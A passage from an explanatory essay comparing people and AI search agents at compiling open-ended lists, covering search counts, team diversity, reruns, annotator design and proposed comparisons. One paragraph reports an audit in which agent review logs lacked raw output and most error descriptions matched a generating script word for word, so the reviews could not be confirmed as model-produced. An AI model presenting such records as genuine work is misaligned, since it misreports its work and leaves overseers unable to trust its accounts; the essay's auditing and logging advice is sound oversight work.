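An agent that searches more doesn't necessarily do better. In Jeong's tests, the two agents that made the most searches per table, averaging 66 and 57, were among the weakest, while GPT-5.5 came first on complete rows with an average of 33. The number of searches is therefore a poor sign of how thoroughly an agent has looked. These were different models, though, so the tests don't show that a given agent would do worse with more searches.

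People probably differ more than models do, judging by the forecasting figures and by how little Saracevic and Kantor's searchers had in common. A person can also phone a town hall or remember a museum they visited on holiday. But if everyone on a team starts by asking the same assistant, much of that diversity disappears.

Agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because the team can start an agent afresh 50 times to measure how often it finds a particular museum, while a person can't forget the museum and search again. Agents' logs are also useful if they are the originals. Song audited the records of 900 review sessions and found that the 360 same-model sessions had no raw output. For one run of 30 sessions, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced those reviews, so excluded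 the run. A team should have its software save each query and page during the search, rather than ask the agent for an account afterwards.

A person and an agent can count as two annotators if the person searches first, without AI, and locks their list before seeing the agent's. A person who only checks the agent's finds is a reviewer and doesn't count as a separate searcher. Such a review also doesn't help much with mistakes that the person and the agent share, as Huang and colleagues' first audit showed.

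None of these studies gave one open-ended list question to people, agents and mixed teams with the same budget. Three comparisons would be especially useful:

| Compare | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| Four runs of one model with one run each of four equally good models | Whether changing the model finds items that repetition doesn't |
| Four models with four people who don't use AI | Whether people reach items that all the models miss |
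| Two people and two models with each of those teams | Whether people and models have opposite weaknesses |

To count what every team missed, the researchers would need a set of obscure qualifying items that they had collected by other means, such as letters to town halls, and had kept off the web.
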